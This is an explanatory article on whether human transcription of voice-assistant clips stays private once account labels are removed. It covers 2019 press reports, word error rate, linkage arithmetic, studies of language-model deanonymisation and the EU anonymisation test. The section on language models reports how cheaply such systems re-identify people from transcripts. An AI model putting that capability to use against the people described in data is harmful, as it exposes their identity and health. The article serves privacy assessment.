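# Human transcription of voice-assistant recordings: whether removing personal labels makes it safe

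## Why people transcribe voice-assistant recordings, and what "no PII labels" means

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant answer spoken requests through a phone, a watch or a home speaker. Their makers improve the speech recognition partly by having people, called transcribers, listen to a sample of real recordings and write down what was said or correct an existing transcript. Each recording is a short, separately stored clip, and transcribers may be employees or contractors. The practice drew little public notice until 2019, when journalists described it at Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft within a few months. The companies replied that transcribers receive clips without the customer's name or account. Even if that is true, a clip can still identify the speaker or reveal private information, because people say names, addresses and illnesses aloud,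 and a transcriber may recognize the voice.

### From wake word to corrected transcript

Amazon's Echo smart speaker continuously checks the sound in the room for the acoustic pattern of its wake word, the word or phrase that starts a recording. The wake word is "Alexa" unless the owner changes it. The Echo doesn't store audio or send it out of the house until it finds a match, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. It then streams audio to Amazon's servers, which run a second, more powerful check for the wake word and end the stream if that check fails.

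Recordings can start slightly before the assistant is activated. Amazon says in *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* that its recordings start a fraction of a second early. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that recordings by Gemini, its newer assistant, may start a few seconds early. A clip can therefore include the end of whatever people were saying before anyone addressed the assistant.

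Software called a recogniser then turns the audio into text, and other software acts on it. Amazon ties the request to the customer's account, while Apple ties it to a random code. If the customer's settings allow storage, the company keeps the audio clip, a machine transcript and some data about the request, such as the type of device.

Recordings from accidental activations can also reach human transcribers. The name "Alex" or a television may set off an Echo. A Bloomberg investigation, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted in April 2019, reported that the French *avec sa* can be mistaken for "Alexa" and the Spanish *hecho* for "Echo".

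The company draws a sample of the stored clips for people to check. Bloomberg reported that Amazon's transcribers typed out the speech and added notes on its meaning, and that the company fed both back into the software. One worker in Boston searched the stored recordings for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and marked that the customer meant the singer. Two workers in Bucharest described nine-hour shifts with as many as 1,000 clips per person. At that top rate, a transcriber has about 32 seconds per clip, before subtracting breaks, and any safeguard that relies on the transcriber stopping to think has to fit within that time.

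The task varies between companies. According to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), its reviewers, whom it calls graders, compared a recording with its machine transcript and judged whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had transcribed the words correctly and whether the response was suitable. Amazon's transcribers had to write out accidental recordings too, whereas Google told its reviewers in 2019 to transcribe only speech directed at Google and leave out background conversation.

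### Why a person has to write it down

A recogniser learns from audio clips paired with reference transcripts, which record what the speaker really said. During training, the recogniser produces its own text for each clip, a program compares that text with the reference transcript, and the training procedure adjusts the recogniser's internal numbers to make the correct words more probable next time. The recogniser's own output is a poor substitute for the reference transcript, since any recogniser gets a perfect score when measured against itself. Amazon's stock example is a customer who asks for the weather in Austin and gets the weather in Boston. The log shows what looks like an ordinary request about Boston, so somebody has to listen to the recording to find the mistake.

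The same reasoning explains why companies want real recordings. Newcomb (2019), in *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I.*, quoted Nico Acosta of Twilio, which provides a platform for building Alexa apps, as saying that every speech engine needs real-world audio and a human to transcribe it. Richard Ford of the security firm Forcepoint told her that the best training data contains the mess of actual use, such as barking dogs, background noise, and people changing their minds halfway through. He thought companies could pay volunteers to share recordings but doubted that the data would be realistic enough. In *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*, from July 2019, Google said it needed language experts who know the accents and nuances of each language.

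Reference transcripts also supply the score. The usual measure is word error rate, which counts the changes needed to turn the reference into the recogniser's output and divides by the length of the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the deletions (a missing word), I the insertions (a word nobody said) and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a customer asks "what is the weather in Austin today" and the recogniser returns "what is weather in Boston for today".

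| Reference | what | is | the | weather | in | Austin | – | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | what | is | – | weather | in | Boston | for | today |
| Error | | | deletion | | | substitution | insertion | |

There is one error of each kind, and the reference has seven words, so the rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%.

The measure is crude because it counts a missing "the" and a wrong city as equal errors, although only the wrong city spoils the answer. Errors in names are often the kind that matter. Apple gave uncommon names as its example of words for which Siri may need help from the user's contact list. An assistant has to get the name right to call the right person, so a company has a practical reason to want accurate transcripts of the words that identify people.

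### Two things "no PII labels" can mean

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that points to a particular person. A PII label is a field or tag beside a clip that either identifies someone or marks the words that identify them. When a company says that its clips are "not annotated with PII", it may mean either that no label identifies anyone or that no label marks the identifying words.

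"No PII labels" may mean that the company has removed the account fields, so the transcriber sees no customer name, email address or account number, and perhaps a random code in their place. Or it may mean that nobody has marked the personal information in the speech itself, for example by noting that the sound between the second and third seconds of a clip is a surname.

Neither removing the account fields from a clip nor leaving its speech unmarked changes what the transcriber hears. Nick Thompson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, made the point in 2019 in CBS News' *"You should feel weird" about Amazon listening to what you say*. He imagined telling Alexa to give something to Major Garrett, a CBS News colleague, and adding that Garrett was being difficult on set. In either case, the transcriber would still hear Garrett's name and the complaint about him. Removing the customer's details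 doesn't protect Garrett, because he isn't the customer. The transcriber would also have to type his name, which would let anyone with access to the transcript search for it.

Leaving identifying words untagged protects nobody. A person or program must find these words before silencing or covering them, and the tags record where they are. If clips "carry no PII annotations" in this sense, nobody has yet checked them for identifying words.

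Removing account fields helps because it stops a bored or malicious transcriber from simply reading who is speaking. How much it helps depends on which other fields remain. A screenshot that Bloomberg saw in 2019 had no full name or address, but it did have an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number. Apple's current terms, *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, allow a reviewer to see the names of a user's contacts when they are relevant to the request, so a record without an account name can still include the names of people the speaker knows.

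Four terms come up whenever people argue about this, and they are not interchangeable:

- PII is information that points to a particular person, such as a name, address or account number. It is mainly a US term.
- Personal data is the EU's legal term for any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.
- Pseudonymised data has had its direct identifiers replaced by a code, so that someone who holds further information can still find the person.
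- Anonymous data is data from which nobody relevant can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

PII means details that point to someone, and personal data means everything that relates to them. "Pseudonymised" and "anonymous" describe how hard it is to identify the person. Thompson's imaginary clip, with a random code in place of the account number, is clearly not anonymous. It is arguably not pseudonymised either, because anyone who listens can still hear a direct identifier.

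### The companies' defence in 2019

The defence rested on small samples, short clips and the missing account name, and it deserves a fair statement.

Google said in July 2019 that its language experts reviewed around 0.2% of all audio snippets, and that it did not associate the snippets with user accounts during review. It repeated the figure that September in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* and apologised for not making the practice clear. Apple told The Guardian in July 2019 that graders received less than 1% of daily Siri activations, that these clips were typically a few seconds long, and that it did not link them to the user's Apple ID. In August it put the share at less than 0.2% of Siri requests. Both of Apple's figures are upper limits, so they do not conflict. Amazon said only that it used "an extremely small sample", that employees had no "direct access"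 to information identifying the person or account, and that it restricted access to the system with multi-factor authentication, encryption and audits. Microsoft, whose contractors listened to translated Skype calls, cited customers' permission and confidentiality agreements, as Vanian and Pressman (2019) reported in *How Amazon, Apple, Google, and Microsoft Created an Eavesdropping Explosion*.

These limits do reduce the privacy risk. At 0.2%, any one request has a 1 in 500 chance of being heard by a person, and a few seconds of speech usually reveal less than a phone call would. Most requests are for music, timers and the weather, and Bloomberg's sources described the work as mostly mundane.

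It is easy to read too much into these percentages, though. A household that makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 a year, so at 0.2% it should expect people to hear about seven of them. That estimate assumes clips are chosen at random, but the worker who searched for "Taylor Swift" was not choosing them that way. If a company assigns its language experts to the speech its software recognizes worst, speakers of less common languages and dialects may well have a larger share of their clips heard than the average suggests. The percentage also doesn't measure how much a given clip reveals. Amazon's phrase "direct access" is similarly limited, because it covers what the screen displays but not what a transcriber might work out from the speech.

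### Whether people still listen in 2026

They do, at all three companies, though two of them now ask first.

In May 2026, Amazon's FAQs still described humans reviewing an extremely small sample of Alexa interactions and included the Austin and Boston example. Besides word recognition, reviewers now check whether Alexa's answer to a question about current events was accurate and suitably personalised. Customers can change how Amazon uses their recordings in the privacy settings.

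Apple stores audio only from users who opt in, and only its own employees may listen to it. The random code attached to a request now changes several times an hour, whereas in 2019 one code stayed with a device's data for six months. The change is an improvement because a lasting code lets someone collect many clips from one speaker and combine the information in them.

Google describes the work most explicitly. According to *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity*, trained reviewers "listen to, transcribe, and annotate" samples from Assistant users who turn on an audio setting that is off by default. Gemini has a similar setting, also off by default, and human reviewers hear some of the audio from people who turn it on. Google is less clear about Gemini for Home, the household version it is gradually rolling out. It tells customers in *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*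 that it trains models on saved activity, but the page does not mention human listeners.

The bigger change since 2019 is that much of the human review has moved from audio to text. Apple's default terms, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, let the company keep transcripts of Siri requests and review some of them even when the user has not opted in to audio storage. Its support page *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* allows only employees to hear audio, but doesn't restrict other samples to employees. Google says on its safety site that human reviewers, including third parties, read and annotate the text of Assistant conversations. Text review is an improvement because reviewers don't hear the speaker's voice, but the transcript still contains Major Garrett's name if the recogniser got it right.

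Removing the link between a recording and an account can also prevent the customer from having the recording deleted. Amazon warns that a deletion request may not apply to de-identified copies that it no longer links to the account. If Google's service providers have reviewed a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes the activity. Google says this is because the chat isn't linked to the account.

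## Checking what a recording still reveals

After a company removes the account fields from a clip, four things can still reveal a person's identity: the remaining data attached to the clip, the words people say, the sound of their voices, and the background noise and any links to other clips. The people running a transcription programme can check all four by opening a clip exactly as a transcriber receives it.

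In an invented example, a woman uses her smart speaker to leave a message, and the transcriber receives nine seconds of audio. She says, "It's Ruth Dunmore, I can't make Dr Pallister's kidney clinic on Tuesday at half nine." A man behind her says, "Ask if Tom can drive you Thursday." A radio is playing traffic news from a local station. The transcriber's screen shows only the recording and a random code.

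| Where to look | What to check | What the invented clip gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Data beside the clip | Every field the transcriber can see, and every tool that will accept a number from the screen | Only a random code, which is harmless if it opens nothing else |
| Words | Names, addresses, phone numbers, employers and appointments, including details that identify someone only in combination | Her full name, her doctor, the type of clinic and the time of the appointment |
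| Voices | Whether an acquaintance, or software with another recording, could recognize the speaker | Her voice and the man's, both undisguised |
| Background and links | Other people, broadcasts, announcements, and any code that several clips share | The area the radio station serves, and every other clip with the same code |

Her words alone can identify her. Several women may share the name Ruth Dunmore, but few live near a kidney clinic with a Dr Pallister, and a transcriber who searched for both names would probably find the right town. The transcriber also learns that she is probably a kidney patient.

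Even with her name silenced, a receptionist at the clinic could identify her by matching the doctor and the time to one line in the appointment book, while a contractor in another country would have little to identify her by. How much a clip reveals depends on what the listener already knows or can look up. European data protection law uses a similar idea to test whether a person is identifiable.

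### The data beside the clip

In 2019, some of Amazon's reviewers could look up much more about a customer than the company's first public statement suggested. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's reprint of Bloomberg's first report described a screen that showed an account number, a first name and a serial number. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's assurance that employees had no "direct access" to identifying information, though a charitable reading is that workers needed at least one more step to identify a person from those fields.

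In Bloomberg's second report, two weeks later, five employees described how some reviewers could find customers' home addresses. The Daily Herald ran the story as *Amazon's Alexa reviewers can access customers' home addresses*. Some reviewers used a tool that displayed clips alongside data about the device, including its latitude and longitude. In a demonstration, an Amazon worker pasted a customer's coordinates into Google Maps and, in less than a minute, found what appeared to be the customer's house and address. Two employees believed that the vast majority of the Alexa data group, which had thousands of members, had access to the tool until recently.

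A smaller group of workers could, according to one employee, type in a customer's ID number and see the home and work addresses and phone numbers the customer had entered in the Alexa app. If the customer had shared a contact list, the workers could also see the contacts' names, numbers and email addresses.

Amazon had ordinary reasons for holding this information. It used location to give a customer in Ashland, Oregon, the weather there and not in Ashland, Michigan. It displayed contacts so that, when a customer said "Send a message to Laura", a reviewer could check that the transcriber had written the name correctly. But transcribers may not need to see everything Amazon has good reason to store. Someone correcting the word "Ashland" needs at most the name of a town, not coordinates precise enough to find the customer's home.

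In its reply to the second report, Amazon said that it gave access to internal tools only to a limited number of employees who needed them to train and improve the service, prohibited any other use of customer data, and regularly audited access. Bloomberg found no indication that anyone had tried to track down a customer, and the coordinates were sometimes imprecise or belonged to somewhere other than the Echo's location. Amazon was also restricting what workers could see and use. A panel that had displayed contacts' full phone numbers a year earlier now hid some of the digits, and after Bloomberg's first report some workers lost access to tools that they had used before but may never have needed.

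The US government later made a similar complaint in court, on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees could access Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, that about half of them had no business need to, and that many didn't work on Alexa products. It also alleged that Amazon used persistent identifiers to link children's recordings and transcripts to profiles containing the child's name, birth date and gender.

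In August 2019 Amazon began letting customers opt out of human review of their recordings, as Drozdiak and Turner (2019) reported in *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy*. An opt-out reduces the number of customers whose clips people hear, but it doesn't change what a transcriber can look up about the rest.

It is better to use a transcriber's login, start from a clip, and count the steps to a name or an address than to list the fields on the main screen. A list of those fields would have missed most of what Bloomberg found, because the addresses and contacts were in other tools. A customer number reveals little unless the transcriber can enter it in another tool, such as a customer database, and find the address.

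### The words people say

Google's transcribers had less information on their screens, but journalists still found the people recorded. A team at the Belgian broadcaster VRT heard more than a thousand clips from Google Home speakers and the Assistant phone app for the July 2019 VRT NWS report *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor had shown the journalists the system that transcribers used, and three sources confirmed how it worked. Google had replaced each user name with a serial number.

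Most of the clips were deliberate requests, including many medical questions. In 153 of them, up to 15% of the total, the speaker had clearly not said "Okay Google". These included bedroom conversations, parents talking with their children, heated arguments, and professional phone calls full of private information.

The journalists could hear addresses and other sensitive details in the recordings, which they said made it easy to find the people concerned. When the journalists played them the recordings, one man said the voice was undeniably his, and a couple from Waasmunster, in Flanders, immediately recognized their son and grandchild.

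VRT NWS also explained that transcribers often find out who is speaking when they look up spellings. They have to write out each clip as accurately as possible, including coughs, so when they don't know how to spell a personal name, a company name or an address, they have to search for it on Google or Facebook.

Transcribers can identify people this way without curiosity or malice, and a diligent transcriber will identify more people than a careless one. A rule against investigating speakers won't prevent it if another rule requires transcribers to spell names correctly. People with unusual names probably bear most of the risk, because a rare surname needs checking and may belong to a single family. Nobody has to look up "John Smith", and the results would point to no one in particular. Amazon's contact panel served the same purpose as these searches. In both programmes, workers came across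 information about who the names belonged to because they had to get the names right.

Google's instructions did little to stop this. Transcribers had specific directions only for account numbers and passwords, which they marked as sensitive, and not for details such as spoken names, home addresses or illnesses.

Google's spokesman for Belgium gave the broadcaster the 0.2% figure and said Google didn't link the clips to personal or identifiable information. In a statement that month, Google treated the affair mainly as a leak. It said a reviewer had violated its data security policies by passing on confidential Dutch audio, and that it would take action and review its safeguards. By September, Google had paused transcription worldwide and was promising "an extra layer of privacy filters", which it didn't describe.

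Without the leak, the journalists might never have heard the clips. But they worked from the same audio that the transcribers heard, so a transcriber could have traced the same people. Google's statement that it had not linked the clips to identifiable information fairly described the fields in the file but was wrong about the recordings themselves. VRT NWS didn't report how many speakers it tried and failed to find, so its test shows that a listener can trace people from such clips, but not how often.

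### How often people say something identifying

Several researchers have counted names and other identifiers in recorded speech, but none of the counts below comes from a random sample of ordinary assistant requests.

The closest available evidence is a test set from Portal, Facebook's video-calling device. *G2G* (2019) describes 54,700 utterances from employees' households that had agreed to let the company review their voice activity. The paper calls the utterances anonymized, yet about 12,200 of them, or 22%, contain a name from the user's contact list. The others may still include the names of cities, songs and artists. The 22% is probably well above the rate for a kitchen speaker, because people use Portal to call each other and the engineers wanted to test how well their software recognized names. Many of the names, such as "Laura" in "Call Laura", would also do little to help a stranger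 identify the speaker unless the stranger could see the contact list.

Names make up a small share of the words in phone conversations. Cohn, Laish and colleagues (2019), in *Audio De-identification*, marked the identifying words in 576 recorded conversations in English. They tagged 1.8% to 2.0% of all words, using broad labels that included countries, professions, holidays and seasons. Names alone made up about 0.2%, or just over three words in an average conversation of about 1,500. If people spoke to assistants in the same way, a ten-word clip would contain about 0.02 name words on average, so at most about 2% of such clips would include a name. At most about 20% would include a word with any of the labels.

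Conversations between doctors and patients contain names roughly twice as often. *End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data* (2022) reports that identifiers made up 1.4% of the words in about 1,000 hours of these conversations and 2.1% of the audio time, or about 21 hours. Dates accounted for 45% of the identifying words, and the names of patients or doctors for 30%. Doctors spoke 81% of the identifying words, so patients would have gained little privacy by not saying their own names.

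These figures suggest that between 2% and 20% of assistant clips contain a potentially identifying word, with requests for music and timers near the bottom of the range and calls and messages near the top. That range is too wide for planning, but a programme can narrow it by having a few authorised employees listen to a random sample and count the clips from which they could identify somebody. If they find 20 in a sample of 400, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The sample has to include accidental recordings, since those are the most likely to contain conversation.

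Apple's researchers evidently thought that removing account identifiers was not enough. For *Noise Robust Named Entity Understanding for Voice Assistants* (2020), they drew a random sample of Siri transcripts that carried no Apple ID or email address. Before giving the sample to annotators, they removed transcripts that were too long, contained rare words or referred to contacts. Filtering for rare words makes sense because they include unusual surnames.

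### The voice and the room

A transcriber may recognize a speaker who never gives a name, as the couple in Waasmunster recognized their son. That is unlikely for any one clip when a company has millions of customers. It is more likely when the speaker is a public figure, or when a few people handle all the recordings from a small language area. VRT NWS reported that only around a dozen people in Flanders and the Netherlands listened to the Dutch clips. Software can do the same with only a second recording of the speaker for comparison. In *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026) measured error rates of 0.4% to 10.5% for software matching undisguised voices.

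The checker should listen to the clip in the transcriber's own tool rather than rely on a description of it. In April 2019 Google said that it distorted the audio its reviewers heard, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted on the website Six Colors. Three months later the Belgian journalists reported no distortion. Clips from the phone app had the quality of a telephone call, and most of those from the home speakers were very clear.

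Background sound matters mainly for what it adds to the words. A local radio station or a platform announcement suggests a place, and a school bell suggests a time. Bavo Van den Heuvel, a security expert whom VRT NWS consulted, pointed out that a device might be recording in a doctor's surgery or during police business. In a clip from a small surgery, the setting can reveal that an unnamed speaker is a patient there.

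### People who never used the device

Ruth Dunmore's clip exposes three people besides her, none of whom asked the assistant for anything. The man behind her was talking to her. Dr Pallister and Tom weren't in the room, so they have no way of knowing that the clip exists.

Recordings often capture people other than the account holder. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Each owner heard up to five randomly chosen recordings from their own account and said who was mainly speaking. The main speaker was the owner in 53.5% of recordings, someone else in the household in 32.4% and a guest in 4.3%. Owners attributed at least 6.75% of the recordings to children. More than a third of the recordings were therefore mainly of someone whose name was never in the owner's account fields.

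The true share of clips with another person's voice is probably higher, because the researchers asked only about the main speaker and left out recordings the assistant had already recognized as mistakes. The owners didn't consider their own recordings especially sensitive, which supports the companies' point that most clips are mundane. But the owners were more protective of recordings of children and guests.

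A device that records continuously picks up more of other people's speech. In *Before You Say It* (2026), 14 participants spent 7 to 10 days wearing a smartwatch that recorded whenever it detected speech. Of the 15,066 utterances captured, 43% came from someone other than the wearer. A voice assistant's accidental recording of a dinner conversation is more like these recordings than like a request for the weather.

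Neither study counts people whom a speaker merely mentions, such as Dr Pallister. A checker therefore needs to ask whether the clip identifies anyone, because asking only about the customer would miss most of the people in this example.

### When clips share a code

A clip that reveals nothing by itself can become revealing when it is linked to another. Amazon staff in Bucharest described workloads of up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. If 5% of clips identified the speaker, a figure assumed only for illustration, a transcriber with that workload would hear about 50 such clips per shift, or one every 11 minutes.

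Now suppose that 20 clips from one speaker carry the same random code. Each clip has a 95% chance of not identifying the speaker. The chance that none of the 20 does is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

That one clip also identifies the speaker in the other 19. Anyone who can search by the code can now find out that Ruth Dunmore requested a certain song, set an alarm for five in the morning and asked about a drug's side effects, even though she gave no name in those requests.

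The result depends heavily on both assumed numbers:

| Clips with the same code | If 1% identify the speaker | If 5% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 64% figure overestimates the share of people exposed because it assumes that clips are independent, so that one identifying clip from a speaker makes another no more or less likely. In practice, identifying clips cluster by speaker, since some users dictate messages all day and others only set timers. If all the identifying clips came from 5% of users, only 5% of the sets of 20 would identify anybody, although those sets would contain many identifying clips.

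Twenty clips is also a lot for transcribers to hear from one user. In 2019, Apple kept the code for six months, long enough to cover about 1,800 requests from a household making ten a day. If people reviewed 0.2% of those requests, they would hear about four, which gives a 19% chance of identification at the assumed 5% per clip. The stored recordings are at greater risk, because an employee who can search all of them by code can go from one identifying clip to all 1,800 from that household.

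The arithmetic understates the risk in one way, because it counts a speaker as identified only when a single clip is enough. Ordinary details from several clips can also identify someone when combined. A weather request for a village, a reminder about choir practice and a call to a particular school may each fit hundreds of people but together fit only one. Search logs carry the same risk because they are also long series of short requests from one person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites AOL's 2006 release of its users' search logs as a real incident of this type.

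### What language models can work out from transcripts

Putting such details together used to take a patient investigator. Studies from 2026 show that language models with web search can now do it quickly and very cheaply from text alone.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of them mentioned published work, and a model matched six of those interviews to the specific publication. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author and so identified the interviewee. Anthropic responded that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they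 wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That description also applies to removing account names from voice clips.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. The system correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. It cost $1 to $4 per person. The researchers point out that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most. They also judged that the system had identified 9 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify from the Anthropic interviews, though nobody could confirm those answers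 with certainty.

The success rate is much lower for a less select group. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). They also built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had web pages about them. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. Most voice-assistant users are probably more like the Anthropic interviewees than the Reddit users with web pages, so 3.4% is the more relevant figure, though it may be too low because it counts only verified matches.

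Transcripts of assistant requests also contain much less identifying information than the interviews. The synthetic interviewees each gave around 800 words about their careers, as much speech as 80 ten-word clips. No model can identify the speaker from a single transcript that says "set a timer for ten minutes". A few hundred transcripts under one code reveal much more, because they include the errands, contacts and places of someone's daily life. None of these studies tested voice-assistant transcripts, so the rate at which their speakers could be identified is unknown.

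Wen and Li took a sample of transcripts in which models had identified the person, and masked the names of people, places and other entities. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them from the description that remained. They also found that three models whose weights anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the synthetic interviews without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking the web on a transcriber's computer would therefore stop the look-ups that the Belgian journalists described, but it would not protect a well-known person whose transcript someone had copied to another machine.

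Li expects the risk to grow as models improve and people publish more material that can be matched to a transcript. A company that keeps transcripts for years would have to recheck the old transcripts, since a check done in 2026 shows only what a listener or a model could find out in 2026.

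## Deciding whether European data protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. It would not require a company with truly anonymous clips to ask speakers' permission for transcription, tell them about it or ever delete the clips. Few sets of real clips are truly anonymous. For the company that makes the assistant, they are almost always personal data, even when the transcriber sees only a random code. The harder cases involve outsiders who receive clips for their own purposes. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU, such as an assistant maker in California, if they offer services to people inside it.

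### The test and its order

The definition of personal data, in Article 4(1) of the GDPR, gives a test in two parts:

1. Does the information relate to a person?
2. If it does, can anyone identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used?

If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous. The wording about means comes from Recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble. The fullest recent explanation of the test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators.

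Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. In the invented clip, Ruth Dunmore's message about the kidney clinic relates to her by content because it describes her appointment. The clip also relates to Dr Pallister and Tom. A log of when a smart speaker was in use is mainly about the device, but it relates to the household if someone could use it to see when its members are out. Nearly every clip of human speech passes this part of the test, so most disputes are about whether anyone can identify the person.

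The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from other people in a given context, making it possible to treat them differently. A name can do this, but an appointment time may be enough for a clinic's receptionist. Data can be anonymous even if the chance of identification isn't zero. The chance has to be insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is against the law.

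The answer may also differ between two organisations holding the same file, because it depends largely on whose means of identifying the speaker count. The EU's highest court addressed that question in 2025.

### Coded comments and a contractor: *EDPS v SRB*

In June 2017 the Spanish bank Banco Popular went into resolution, the EU procedure for failing banks. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency in charge, then had to decide whether the former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It invited them to comment on its preliminary decision, replaced the commenters' identities with codes, and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which it had asked to value the effects of the resolution.

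Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the supervisor's decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the General Court.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the EU, sets out three holdings. The case involved comments passed to Deloitte, much as a transcription programme passes clips to a transcription firm. It arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR.

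One was that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, because it expresses that person's thinking. The supervisor therefore did not need to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments to establish this. A user who tells Alexa that a colleague is being difficult has produced information that relates to both of them.

The holding most helpful to companies was that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. If replacing names with codes effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anybody, which depends on the circumstances, the data isn't personal for that recipient.

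But the SRB lost on the duty to inform people, which requires an organisation collecting personal data to tell them who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. The Court treated this duty as part of the relationship between the commenters and the SRB. It therefore considered whether the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later. An assistant's maker is in the same position as the SRB if it knows the customer's account when the recording arrives. It can't leave its transcription contractor out of the privacy notice just because the contractor sees only codes.

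The analogy is weaker for the second holding. A code can keep a recipient from identifying someone if only the sender can connect it to a name, but it doesn't hide a surname said aloud in the recording. A company can rely on this holding only after it has dealt with identifying details in the speech itself, and even then the Court said only that pseudonymisation *may* be enough.

### Who might identify a speaker, and by what means

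The EDPB's draft interprets means of identification fairly broadly. Ordinary attributes count if together they fit only one person, and one of the draft's examples is "the one with the northern accent". A transcriber who doesn't recognize a voice can usually still hear an accent, and an accent combined with a village and a type of job may be enough to identify the speaker.

Searching the web also counts as a means of identifying someone, and so does hiring somebody with skills the recipient lacks. The name searches that Google's Dutch-language transcribers made to check spellings would clearly qualify. It is becoming harder to argue that identification is too slow or expensive, because the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and money it takes. Lermen and colleagues' finding that their system cost a few dollars per person is consistent with this.

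The people who might use these means include rogue employees, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. A company only has to consider those who might plausibly obtain the data. For a transcription programme, that clearly includes rogue employees, given the 2019 leak of Google's Dutch clips. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that staff have no motive to identify anyone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify a speaker by accident.

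A legal ban can make a means of identification unlikely to be used, since people generally obey the law, though evidence of past breaches in similar situations can rebut that assumption. The parties to a contract, however, can revise or ignore its terms, so the EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical measures. The confidentiality agreements that Microsoft cited in 2019 would therefore help, but they could not by themselves make a clip anonymous.

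Large sets of clips face a further difficulty. If a dataset contains both personal and anonymous data, and the holder doesn't handle the two separately, the EDPB wants the holder to treat the whole set as containing personal data. Suppose that only one clip in 1,000 identifies anybody. The chance that a random set of 5,000 clips contains at least one such clip is:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993, or about 99%

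A company can avoid this by separating the clips that identify people from the rest, but it has to find them first. An average such as "99.9% of our clips identify nobody" is not enough, because anonymisation has to work for every person in the set.

### Running the three criteria on a set of clips

The draft also contains a technical check with three criteria, which update a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. If a dataset meets all three, its holder can safely treat it as anonymous. If it fails one, the data may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

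No Record Isolation means that the dataset contains no unique combination of details about one person. A "record" is everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person, so 20 clips under one code form a single record, however the company stores them. Larger records are more likely to be unique.

The No Linkage criterion concerns whether a record can be matched to information about the same person held elsewhere. A dataset is likely to meet it if nobody has recorded the same or related information anywhere else.

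No Inference means that nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns a single identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. For example, "Ruth Dunmore is probably a kidney patient" is both specific and meaningful, while "Many people over 60 have kidney trouble" is neither.

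The EDPB recommends mapping the data before applying these criteria, because a dataset containing names or phone numbers is plainly personal and needs no further test. Most sets of unedited clips will need only this step, so the criteria are more useful for edited sets. The table applies them to four invented examples. The verdicts are judgments, and a regulator might disagree with them.

| Dataset | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference | Likely result |
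|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited clips, including Ruth Dunmore's | Fails | Fails | Fails | Personal data, obvious from the mapping |
| The same clips with names silenced, voices unchanged and one code per speaker | Fails, because the voices and the groups of requests are probably unique | Fails if someone can match a voice to another recording or an appointment to a diary | Fails if the match reveals something such as an illness | Personal data, unless a closer look rules out everyone who could make the match |
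| Transcripts reading "set a timer for ten minutes", with no code, date or place | Meets it, if many people made the same request | Meets it | Meets it | Probably anonymous |
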